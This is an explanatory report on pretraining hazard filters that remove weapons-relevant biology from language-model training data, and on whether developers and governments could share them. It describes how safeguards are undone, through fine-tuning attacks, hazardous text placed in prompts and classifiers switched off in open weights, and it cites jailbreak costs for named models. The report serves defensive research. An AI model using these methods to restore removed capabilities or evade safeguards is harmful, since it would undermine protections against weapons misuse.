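# Sharing pretraining hazard filters between AI developers and governments

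## What is a pretraining hazard filter, and which parts of it can be shared?

A pretraining hazard filter is a procedure that finds text thought too dangerous to teach a language model and removes it before the model's main training begins. Most of that text concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Developers have mostly built these filters separately and disclosed little about them, although the work needs scarce experts and sensitive examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, lists "shared filters" for weapons-relevant training data among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

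Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The developer gathers text, often trillions of words and much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next piece of text. The model learns facts as a by-product, so one trained on millions of pages of chemistry can answer chemistry questions. The later stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant, use far less text, so a developer who wants a model never to learn something has to keep it out of the pretraining data.

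Not every cleaning step is a hazard filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a new model's corpus, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. OpenAI went further in 2025 with a model it released for download. It screened the model's corpus for dangerous biological knowledge, reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o (Goldman, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). A filter can evidently be reused on another model, at least within one company.

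Frontier developers, smaller open-weight developers, an industry body and two government bodies might share filters with one another. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and mostly keep the parameters on their own servers. Smaller open-weight developers, such as the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, have much tighter budgets and publish the models they train. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Leading developers exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body. *FMF Information Sharing* describes the March 2025 agreement that governs this exchange. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the American government's main point of contact with developers for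 testing models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests models and runs its own research, including work on hazard filters.

### One document's path through a filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and UK AISI, gives the fullest public description of a hazard filter. The researchers filtered a corpus of about 410 million documents for biology relevant to weapons. They worked with proxy knowledge, which is similar enough to dangerous knowledge to stand in for it in research but is itself fairly harmless.

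The filter first searches each document, such as a veterinary college's page about a cattle disease, for words on a blocklist. This check is crude but takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist of 6,178 terms by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had selected as proxy knowledge. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of documents passed at this stage.

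The cattle page has several such terms, so it goes on to a classifier, a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be hazardous. The developer chooses a threshold and removes documents that score above it. O'Brien and colleagues set theirs at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score could get a document removed. The filter took out about 5% of the documents in a shorter final phase of training; at a threshold of 0.5 it would have taken out about 2%. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and one chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the whole document. As *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out, unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents also removes good text.

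A cautious developer can have a larger model or a person check flagged documents again before removing them, but people cannot read them all. The blocklist alone caught 8.42% of the main corpus, or roughly 34 million documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had a small language model score every document, and they read only samples of what it flagged. Running a filter takes much less computation than training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate it at less than 1% of the total.

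Recall is the share of hazardous texts that a filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly removes. Lowering the threshold raises both. Both also depend heavily on the test. On documents held back for testing, O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had a recall of 98%, and the precision and accuracy they report imply a false positive rate of about 70% on one of their two test sets. The harmless half of that set included many biology papers, as well as web pages that the blocklist had already caught, so the rate is higher there than it would be for the web at large. Over the main corpus, it cannot have been much above 8%, because the blocklist flagged no more than that in total.

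The classifier in a filter is trained and tested on hazard labels, which are expert judgements that mark example texts as hazardous or harmless. These labels are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 examples, 67,517 of them hazardous, but experts had chosen only 15,231 of the hazardous ones. Language models supplied the rest, either by rewriting the expert-chosen papers as lectures, exams and articles or by labelling web pages. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they generated artificial ones. The best method on the artificial test was a large model prompted with a written "constitution" of what counts as harmful, but adding it as a second step made the filter worse on real pretraining text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents did not resemble the real ones closely enough.

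### How a hazard filter differs from other safeguards

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) divides safeguards for open-weight models into three kinds: those that limit access to a capability, those that remove it after pretraining, and those that keep it from forming. A hazard filter is meant to do the third.

In refusal training, which takes place after pretraining, the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline. The model learns to decline similar requests, but the underlying knowledge remains in its parameters. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo the effect.

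Classifiers on a deployed model are easy to mistake for a pretraining filter because the technology is much the same. They check what a user types and what the model returns, and block an exchange that scores too high. Anthropic took the method for its pretraining filter from a classifier of this kind, which it had developed against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). Mistakes in a pretraining filter are harder to correct, however. A company can adjust a deployed classifier in an afternoon, but the effects of missing a hazardous page or wrongly removing a useful one before training last until someone trains the model again. Deployed classifiers are also of little use against a determined user of an open-weight model because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, anyone who has the weights can switch the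 classifiers off.

Unlearning is an attempt to erase knowledge from a model that already has it. Chen and colleagues turned to filtering partly because it is hard to remove harmful content through unlearning without damaging other abilities. The erasure can also be easy to undo. Tse and colleagues cite work in which retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods.

The case for filtering therefore depends largely on tamper resistance, which means how much further training an attacker needs to restore what a safeguard removed. O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models more than ten times as resistant as models with the post-training safeguards they tried. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone placed it in the prompt.

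### What there is to share, from least to most revealing

Sharing part of a filter can reveal what the organization sharing it trains on, what it spends, and where its methods fall short. It can also create an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Filters inherently carry this risk because a good description of what to remove also shows people what is worth finding.

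Written definitions of what counts as hazardous disclose less than any other part of a filter. For some kinds of data, a definition is nearly the whole filter. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans), and anyone with a catalogued genome database can apply the same rule. Text has no such catalogue, so the recipient gets a guide for its own labellers, or instructions for a large model of the kind that Chen and colleagues found too expensive to run over a full corpus. A general definition reveals little that isn't already published, but a detailed one reveals which topics worry the experts most. Neither reveals much about the giver's business except its policy.

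Error reports would give a filter's recall, its false positive rate and the kinds of documents it misclassifies. A recipient can't build a filter from such a report, but can use it to avoid methods that failed elsewhere. The sensitive part is the list of hazardous documents the filter missed, because readers could use it to guess what the sharing developer's own models may have learned. Companies have been reluctant to share even this much. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the developers that publicly mentioned filtering and found none that gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much, or how it had judged the result.

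A shared test set lets two developers measure their filters against the same documents, and the 70% figure above shows that this is useful. The set must contain hazardous examples, though far fewer than a classifier needs for training, and it becomes less useful once a developer has tuned a filter to it. Sharing it reveals little about the business of whoever shares it, beyond what they think is worth testing. O'Brien and colleagues drew their examples from a project called WMDP, whose makers set access according to sensitivity. They published test questions and gave the underlying collection of hazard-related biology papers to researchers who applied for it, but did not share their blocklist.

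Hosted scoring is a service that returns a classifier's score for submitted text without handing over the classifier or its training data. The host would be a custodian, a body that holds shared hazardous data or classifiers and decides who may use them and how. A recipient could clean a whole corpus this way without possessing anything dangerous. The party sharing the classifier discloses little more than scores, although a patient user with enough queries could work out roughly what the classifier flags. The developer's disclosure is more awkward, because it has to show the host the text it wants scored. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims. Screening with a local blocklist first would reduce the amount of text the developer has to send, but for a corpus like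 O'Brien and colleagues', that would still be tens of millions of documents.

Handing over the classifier's weights solves that problem. The recipient can run the classifier on its own machines, choose its own threshold and train it further for other languages or formats. Google and Meta have already published the weights of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, which screen conversations with deployed models, and Tse and colleagues list releasing a safety classifier as good practice. Sharing a classifier tuned to recognise weapons-relevant science is riskier, because whoever holds it can search any collection of text for the most dangerous material without being observed, and the organisation that shared it cannot take it back. That organisation also gives away the benefit of its labelling work, possibly to a competitor that did not pay for it.

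Filter-builders would most want the labelled text. It lets the recipient train a new classifier whenever a better base model appears, check doubtful judgements, and add its own examples. But sharing it also gives the recipient hazardous documents, with expert labels showing which ones matter. For the giver, the labels are expensive property, and they reveal fairly well what its specialists regard as dangerous.

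A developer that receives an already filtered corpus can start training without doing any filtering itself. But if the original corpus is public, anyone can compare the two versions and recover what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data" out of caution, even though they had worked only with proxies. A commercial developer would also reveal more about its business by sharing its filtered corpus than by sharing any other item on this list, since it keeps the corpus secret from rivals and copyright holders.

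The materials most useful for building a filter are often the most dangerous to share. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models would withstand tampering by retraining them on 24,453 biology papers from the WMDP collection. The same collection had supplied their filter's blocklist and the expert-chosen hazardous examples for its classifier. They think getting such good data may be an attacker's main obstacle, because computing time for a few thousand more training steps is cheap, while the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The WMDP data are only a proxy for the real hazards. A pooled set of labels for the real hazards should make a better filter than any proxy could, but it would also give anyone who stole it the data that attackers would otherwise struggle to get.

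## Do the filters work, and does one developer's filter work for another?

A filter is worth sharing only if it works and still works when another developer runs it on different text. There is fairly good evidence that filters work for models of up to about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but hardly any on whether a filter built for one corpus works on another.

### How much knowledge a filter removes

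For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text in the main phase, then on 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and question-and-answer material in the final phase. The baseline model trained on unfiltered data. For a second model, the researchers removed every document that the blocklist caught, in both phases. For a third, they did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase they removed a document caught by the blocklist only if the classifier also flagged it. This cut the share of documents removed in the final phase from 9.36% to 4.96%.

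O'Brien and colleagues tested hazard-related knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The test is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions. They also ran a version that doesn't show the model the list of options. It measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer separately and counts the most probable one as the model's choice.

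| Test | No filter | Blocklist only | Blocklist, with classifier in final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, options visible (chance 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, options hidden (chance 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge (chance 25%) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, MMLU included | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

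The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but scored about half as far above chance as the baseline when the options were visible. O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 more exam questions to check whether filtering had merely left a model unfamiliar with such questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained.

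The general scores hardly changed on average, but they are too noisy to rule out a small loss. On one of the four tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, the third model beat the baseline by seven points, and removing some virology papers can hardly explain that. The baseline was also weaker in biology than a competitive model would be, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out. It scored 53% on the full biology test, while two open-weight models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67% and 72%.

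The filter used at most 0.83% as much computation as training did. About 70% of that went into building the filter, mainly having a large language model write and label examples, and the rest went into running it over the corpus. A developer who received a finished classifier would therefore avoid most of the computation for filtering, but this would be a small saving relative to training. These figures do not include experts' time.

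The effect was smaller in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting CBRN text. The one that needed the least computing power searched for the names of hazardous things. Another counted words and pairs of words. A third used two language models, one of them specialised in hazardous text, and treated a document as probably hazardous if the specialised model predicted it much better than the ordinary one did. The most successful methods used a language model that the researchers had either trained on labelled examples or prompted with written rules. On artificial test documents, the prompted large model had an F1 score of 0.96, and the small trained model, which the researchers used for the filtering, scored 0.94. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and a perfect score is 1.

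Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. At the model size they call medium, filtering cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The 33% reduction they report is in the margin above the 25% that guessing would score, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% and 50% of the margin when the answer options were visible, but the models and questions differed too much for a close comparison.

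The stated error on each of Anthropic's two scores is 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real. But without filtering, the model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge. The experiment can't show how the same filter would affect a model that knows a lot. General abilities did not drop significantly at the chosen threshold. At stricter settings, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most.

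### How long the ignorance lasts

People can modify an open-weight model after its release, so its score on release day is not enough to judge a filter. To test resistance to tampering, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models (trained them further on a smaller body of text) with two passes over the WMDP biology papers, which came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 updates of the parameters. An attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models substantially resisted the tampering throughout, whereas people had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred updates.

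These tests mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful examples. Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the model. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

Other studies report very different amounts of fine-tuning needed to undo the effect of filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, as a stand-in for hazardous text, out of the training data of models with up to one billion parameters. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers brought it level with an unfiltered one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from the Wikipedia text on which they trained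 a model of 254 million parameters. That model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions, while the other two groups measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text on the subject. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two loss figures are 850-fold apart. The choice of text probably matters too. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but set the target for recovery using journal papers, a format that even the unfiltered model may not have learnt well. A little training on papers could therefore be enough to reach the target without restoring much medical knowledge. A figure for tamper resistance means little without a description of the attack and the test. For models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, *The Effectiveness and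 Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* concludes that filtering is reversible at relatively low cost.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking resisted answering even with the abstract, so the two safeguards complement each other. Every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

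### Newer methods and larger models

Since removing true information helped, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with errors that a layman would miss and one with the content heavily garbled, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This didn't work, because although the models learned the real material slightly more slowly when attacked, their scores rose on most tests. The researchers suspect that reading false text about biology made the models better at guessing answers in biology exams, and that changing facts one at a time didn't teach them a coherent false belief.

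Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a blunter technique. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents that the filter removed. For their largest model, this raised the fine-tuning needed to catch up by a factor of 20, from about 100,000 tokens to about 2.1 million. For their smallest model, the factor was only three. The technique made the models only slightly worse on general text. It requires the removed documents, so a developer who receives an already filtered corpus couldn't use it.

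*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, describes a way to remove less text by classifying individual tokens, so that a developer can drop a sentence about medicine and keep the rest of the page. Medicine is again a stand-in, because models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure. Training either ignores the model's predictions of the marked tokens or replaces those tokens with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less of its ability in biology than when whole documents were removed.

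Developers can also deal with imperfect labels by letting the model learn hazardous material in a known part of its parameters. Shilov and colleagues reserve some parameters for this material, and text labelled as hazardous changes only those. The model trains on text labelled as harmless without using the reserved parameters, while text whose label is uncertain can change any parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

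The method's advantage is that knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text also tends to settle in the reserved parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, and withholding a growing share of the Spanish labels. Ordinary filtering failed quickly as labels went missing, while their method declined more slowly. On Wikipedia, it kept more general knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of biology knowledge, but needed about 6% more computation. Undoing it took 92 million tokens, the same as undoing a strict filter. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related technique for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few at a time. The technique confines hazardous knowledge to sub-networks that the developer can remove.

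It is uncertain whether any of this holds for much larger models, and the trends in small models are mixed. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering became more effective at preventing learning as the models grew. At the largest size, their token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The document-filtered model matched one trained with about one-thirtieth. Glarou and Jaggi's results on how easily an attacker can restore the knowledge are less encouraging. Undoing plain document filtering took 130,000 tokens for a model with 113 million parameters and 100,000 for one with a billion, so the larger model was, if anything, slightly easier to restore.

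Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit might shrink again at larger sizes, because a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in the prompt. They call for experiments beyond seven billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* used a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the largest published size among the experiments described here.

### Running a filter on someone else's corpus

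No one appears to have published a test of one developer's hazard filter on another developer's corpus. In the best-known case of reuse, reported by Goldman, OpenAI ran its GPT-4o filters on the training data of its open-weight model. This reuse took place within one firm, among people who knew how the filters worked and what sort of text they had processed. No error rates were given, and O'Brien and colleagues found OpenAI's disclosures as vague as other developers'. The case therefore shows that reuse is practical, but not how much it reduces accuracy.

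*Deep Ignorance* contains the nearest thing to a transfer test. The filter's training examples were mostly scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, but the final phase of the language model's training drew on several quite different sources. O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of what the filter removed from each. From a collection of academic papers, it mostly removed biomedical and virology papers, as intended. From StackExchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers, most of the removals looked like mistakes, including a question about making compiled software harder to reverse-engineer. Across the sources, the filter also made apparent mistakes on text related to COVID-19, removing a news story about oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

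Language was another weakness, because the classifier was trained only on English. One of the sources contained many translation exercises, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect caused false positives, including one on a French exercise about monitoring droughts. They didn't measure how much hazardous text in other languages got through. A developer with a multilingual corpus would need to know that before relying on the filter, and would probably have to supply its own labelled examples.

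The same filter's error rates also change with the text. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist had the same recall on both of their test sets, but its implied false positive rate was about 54% on the set without web pages and about 70% on the set with them. They didn't measure either rate on the training corpus, because labelling enough of it would have taken a lot of work. Instead, they inferred that recall was high from the models' poor exam results. A recipient can't make that inference without first training a model.

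Artificial test documents are an even weaker guide. Chen and colleagues got misleading results from them when testing a filter for their own company's corpus, so a second developer has even less reason to trust a score the first developer got on text it generated for the test.

Thresholds for different classifiers can't be compared directly. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.0105, and Chen and colleagues reported their main result at a threshold of 0.939. Both classifiers give higher scores to more hazardous text, but on different scales. Even with one classifier, the same threshold can remove different shares of different corpora. At a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase of training and 2.02% in the final phase. Anyone who adopts a classifier therefore has to choose a new threshold using a labelled sample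 of their own text.

Document length has a similar effect. Neither the blocklist nor the classifier adjusts for it, so a book has many more chances than a web page to be flagged, and a developer whose corpus contains many books would lose more text at the same settings. Counting terms per thousand words would help with the blocklist, and Chen and colleagues' name-matching method measures density this way.

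Token-level labels don't transfer directly between developers, because developers split text into tokens differently and a label on one developer's token may cover parts of two of another's. Rathi and Radford had this problem because they produced their labels with a Google model that splits text differently from the models they trained. They relabelled the data, marking a whole token as medical if any part of it was. The mismatch is a minor problem, but anyone who shares token labels should also share their positions in the original text.

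Anyone who uses a shared classifier also adopts its makers' policy on what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues instructed their labelling model to count borderline texts as hazardous and to lean towards doing the same with technical text about COVID. They used documents about offensive computer security as examples of harmless text, which was sensible for a biology filter but makes the classifier unsuitable as a general hazard filter.

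Rathi and Radford provide some indirect evidence of how much a loss of accuracy on a new corpus would matter. They deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels and found that when the error rate is low, even a small increase makes filtering much less effective. A classifier that lost a few points of accuracy could therefore lose much of its protective value. They also found that a stricter threshold can make a poor classifier into an effective filter, provided the developer can discard more harmless text and train a larger model on what remains.

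Rathi and Radford's classifier offers some encouragement for sharing filters. About three-quarters of its training documents were academic papers, yet it did well on a test made up entirely of educational web pages, with an F1 score of 0.894. An off-the-shelf model, adapted to the same task with the same labels, scored 0.812. Rathi and Radford suspect that part of the gain came from first training their own small model on the kind of text it would later classify. That suggests developers could share the labels while each fits a classifier to its own corpus.

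### Is filtering worth it for closed models?

The case for filtering is clearest for open-weight models and disputed for closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. A sceptic can point out that the developer of a closed model already screens prompts and answers, can improve those checks at any time, and can ban a user who keeps trying to get around them. If the model has a search tool, it may look up what the filter removed. The filter's mistakes also affect every customer, including vaccine researchers and doctors.

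Filtering may also hurt a model's performance more when the developer has more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which adding any kind of text always helped, as long as the model was large enough and trained for long enough. This is evidence against the assumption that a developer with plenty of computing power can discard 8% of its documents without making its model worse. But the paper seems to be about filtering for quality, so it doesn't show that removing hazardous biology has a noticeable effect.

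Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had been filtered by removing whole medical documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models didn't have this problem, and the version trained on text with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model.

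*Deep Ignorance* responds to sceptics of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues argue that screening reduces the number of successful attacks but is unlikely to stop all of them, and that a model without the dangerous knowledge has less to give away when screening fails. If determined fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, the developer also has a better argument that the model lacks it. Giving the model search tools adds little, because a person who could find the information through the model could generally have found it without the model.

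They point out that the weakness with prompts can also be useful, because the operator of a closed model can keep the sensitive material in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest releasing the filtered model to the public and training the missing material back into a second version for vetted users. They found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, which should make the second version much cheaper to produce than training a model from scratch.

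These replies show that filtering can be useful for a closed model, but not that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Nobody has published a comparison, at the scale of a leading commercial model, of the attacks a filter stops after screening has failed and the legitimate work it spoils. A developer that fears the theft of its model has a stronger reason to filter, because a thief can remove the screening just as a user of an open-weight model can.

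### Why cyber knowledge is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and fails for general dispositions. To test the claim about dispositions, they used two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data of one of them. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to steer into bad behaviour with examples in the prompt.

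Much of the technical detail in hazardous biology is in specialist papers with a distinctive vocabulary, so a word list alone could clear most of the corpus as safe.

Attacking computers depends much more on general skill. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to read unfamiliar code and notice where the programmer made a careless assumption. A model learns to do that from the same manuals, bug reports and source code that teach it to write software, so a filter strict enough to remove the skill would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Defenders also need to read about the flaws that attackers exploit. A gap in the model's knowledge is also easier to fill, because a model with access to a computer can try something, read the error message and try again, while a would-be weapon-maker needs a laboratory.

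The classifiers are poorly suited to the job too. Rathi and Radford note that only context shows whether the word "virus" is medical or computing-related. A more serious problem is that their classifier recognises text about a subject, while a developer wants to remove text that makes the model more capable of doing harm. They warn that the classifier may miss some very influential passages because nothing in the wording identifies them. This would happen constantly in computer security, where an ordinary programming lesson can be such a passage.

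None of the filtering experiments described here tried to remove cyber knowledge. A developer could still filter out narrow categories, such as collections of working malware. The model would then lack some ready-made tools, but it would still have the programming skill needed to write new ones.

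## What is gained and lost by pooling labels and classifiers?

The case for pooling has four premises: expert labels are scarce, every developer pays a similar fixed cost to build a filter, each developer sees failures that the others miss, and an attacker can turn to whichever model is least protected. If all four hold, developers who pool their material should get better filters for less money. There is good evidence that labels are scarce, but only patchy evidence that developers pay similar fixed costs and that attackers can turn to the least protected model. The evidence is rather discouraging for the claim that developers see different failures.

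### Scarce labels, repeated costs and the weakest model

O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both lacked expert labels, so they used examples written by language models. Biderman told Fortune (Goldman, 2025) that work like EleutherAI's is rare in public research because it is expensive and slow.

Labels from a weak classifier can only partly substitute for better ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier, had it label text, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier improved on the labels it had learned from when judging single tokens, but did consistently worse than the weak one when judging whole documents. A developer that removes whole documents therefore can't count on a better model to make up for poor labels. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or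 sentences were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, so a pool could use one collection of document labels for both kinds of filter.

Experts have to label a training set only once, however many documents the filter later screens, so five developers working separately pay five times for much the same labels. The size of this repeated cost is unknown because no developer has published what its filter cost. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the leading companies have multibillion-dollar valuations, so the WMDP project's $200,000 would matter little to them. They would probably gain more from saving the time of the few specialists who can judge the documents. Felstead also argues that competition can displace safety spending, which is a reason to make safety work cheaper even for rich companies.

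The best recent evidence on the least protected model comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. An attack that worked across every domain tested cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are a better guide to how hard each model is to jailbreak than to what an attacker would actually spend.

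The comparison shows that protection is very uneven. It doesn't show that attackers switch models, though FAR.AI thinks they would, and it covers only safeguards on deployed models. Every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already running publicly described defences against it. This weakens the case for pooling, because the weaker companies evidently didn't fall behind for lack of published methods. Access to hazard labels might make more difference, since they are not public. But a pool can't help a developer that doesn't want to filter, and it can't affect unfiltered open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

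### When a second filter helps

The value of combining filters depends on whether they fail on different documents. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 1 million (0.1%) are hazardous. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate removes 900,000 hazardous documents and misses 100,000. It also removes 9.99 million harmless documents, about 11 for every hazardous one, because harmless documents are much more common.

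Another developer now contributes an equally good filter, and the first developer removes whatever either filter flags. If the filters' errors are independent, the new filter catches 90% of the hazardous documents the old one missed, so recall rises to 99%. The number of harmless documents removed nearly doubles, to 19.88 million. The new filter removes about 110 more harmless documents for each additional hazardous one it catches, ten times as many as before. If the two filters make identical errors, adding the second changes nothing.

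Real filters will fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the hazardous documents, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two filters that each miss 10%, independent errors (ρ = 0) leave 1% uncaught, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5%, which halves the gain from the second filter. The same formula applies to false positives.

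The table extends the illustration to other ways of combining filters. Every filter in it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Filters and rule for removal | Errors | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | – | 100,000 | 9.99 million |
| Two filters, either flags | Independent | 10,000 | 19.88 million |
| Two filters, either flags | Correlation of 0.5 | 55,000 | 14.94 million |
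| Two filters, either flags | Identical | 100,000 | 9.99 million |
| Two filters, both flag | Independent | 190,000 | 99,900 |
| Three filters, at least two flag | Independent | 28,000 | 298,000 |

If the developer took a majority vote of three independent filters, it would miss about a quarter as many hazardous documents as with one filter and wrongly remove only 3% as many harmless ones. Pooling therefore helps most where the contributors' errors differ. A second filter is also worth adding only if it works better than lowering the first one's threshold, which is simpler.

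Chen and colleagues tried something like this within one company. They removed documents flagged by either their trained classifier or their list of hazardous names, and found no consistent improvement in the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping ordinary science. They suspect the classifier already caught most of what the list flagged.

Filters from different companies may also overlap, particularly if language models supply the labels. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The 60% can't go into the formula above because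 it covers only questions that both models got wrong. But it suggests that switching to another company's language model won't reliably produce different errors.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an open-weight model, attacked each with 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests got through. They also ran the attack more than once with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had a correlation of 0.62. They could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards from that baseline. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the safeguard. Measurements of each safeguard separately implied that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but they refused 83%.

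These results may not carry over to pretraining filters. The attacker tailored each prompt to the safeguard, but hardly anyone writes a web page with a hazard filter in mind. The safeguards also ran in sequence, and some changed the prompt before it reached the next one. Still, some documents are probably hard for every filter to classify, just as some requests were easy to get past every safeguard.

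*Poly-Guard* (2025) slightly supports the view that classifiers differ. It reports that the performance of guard models (classifiers like Llama Guard) varies widely across risk categories. But the paper partly attributes this to risks that developers have under-represented, and if they have all neglected the same ones, pooling won't help. Hazard filters could have a similar problem, because Chen and colleagues generated their hazardous test documents from questions in WMDP, which is also the source of O'Brien and colleagues' expert-chosen examples.

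### Labels, classifiers or only a test set

Developers could pool their labels, combine their classifiers, or share nothing but a test set.

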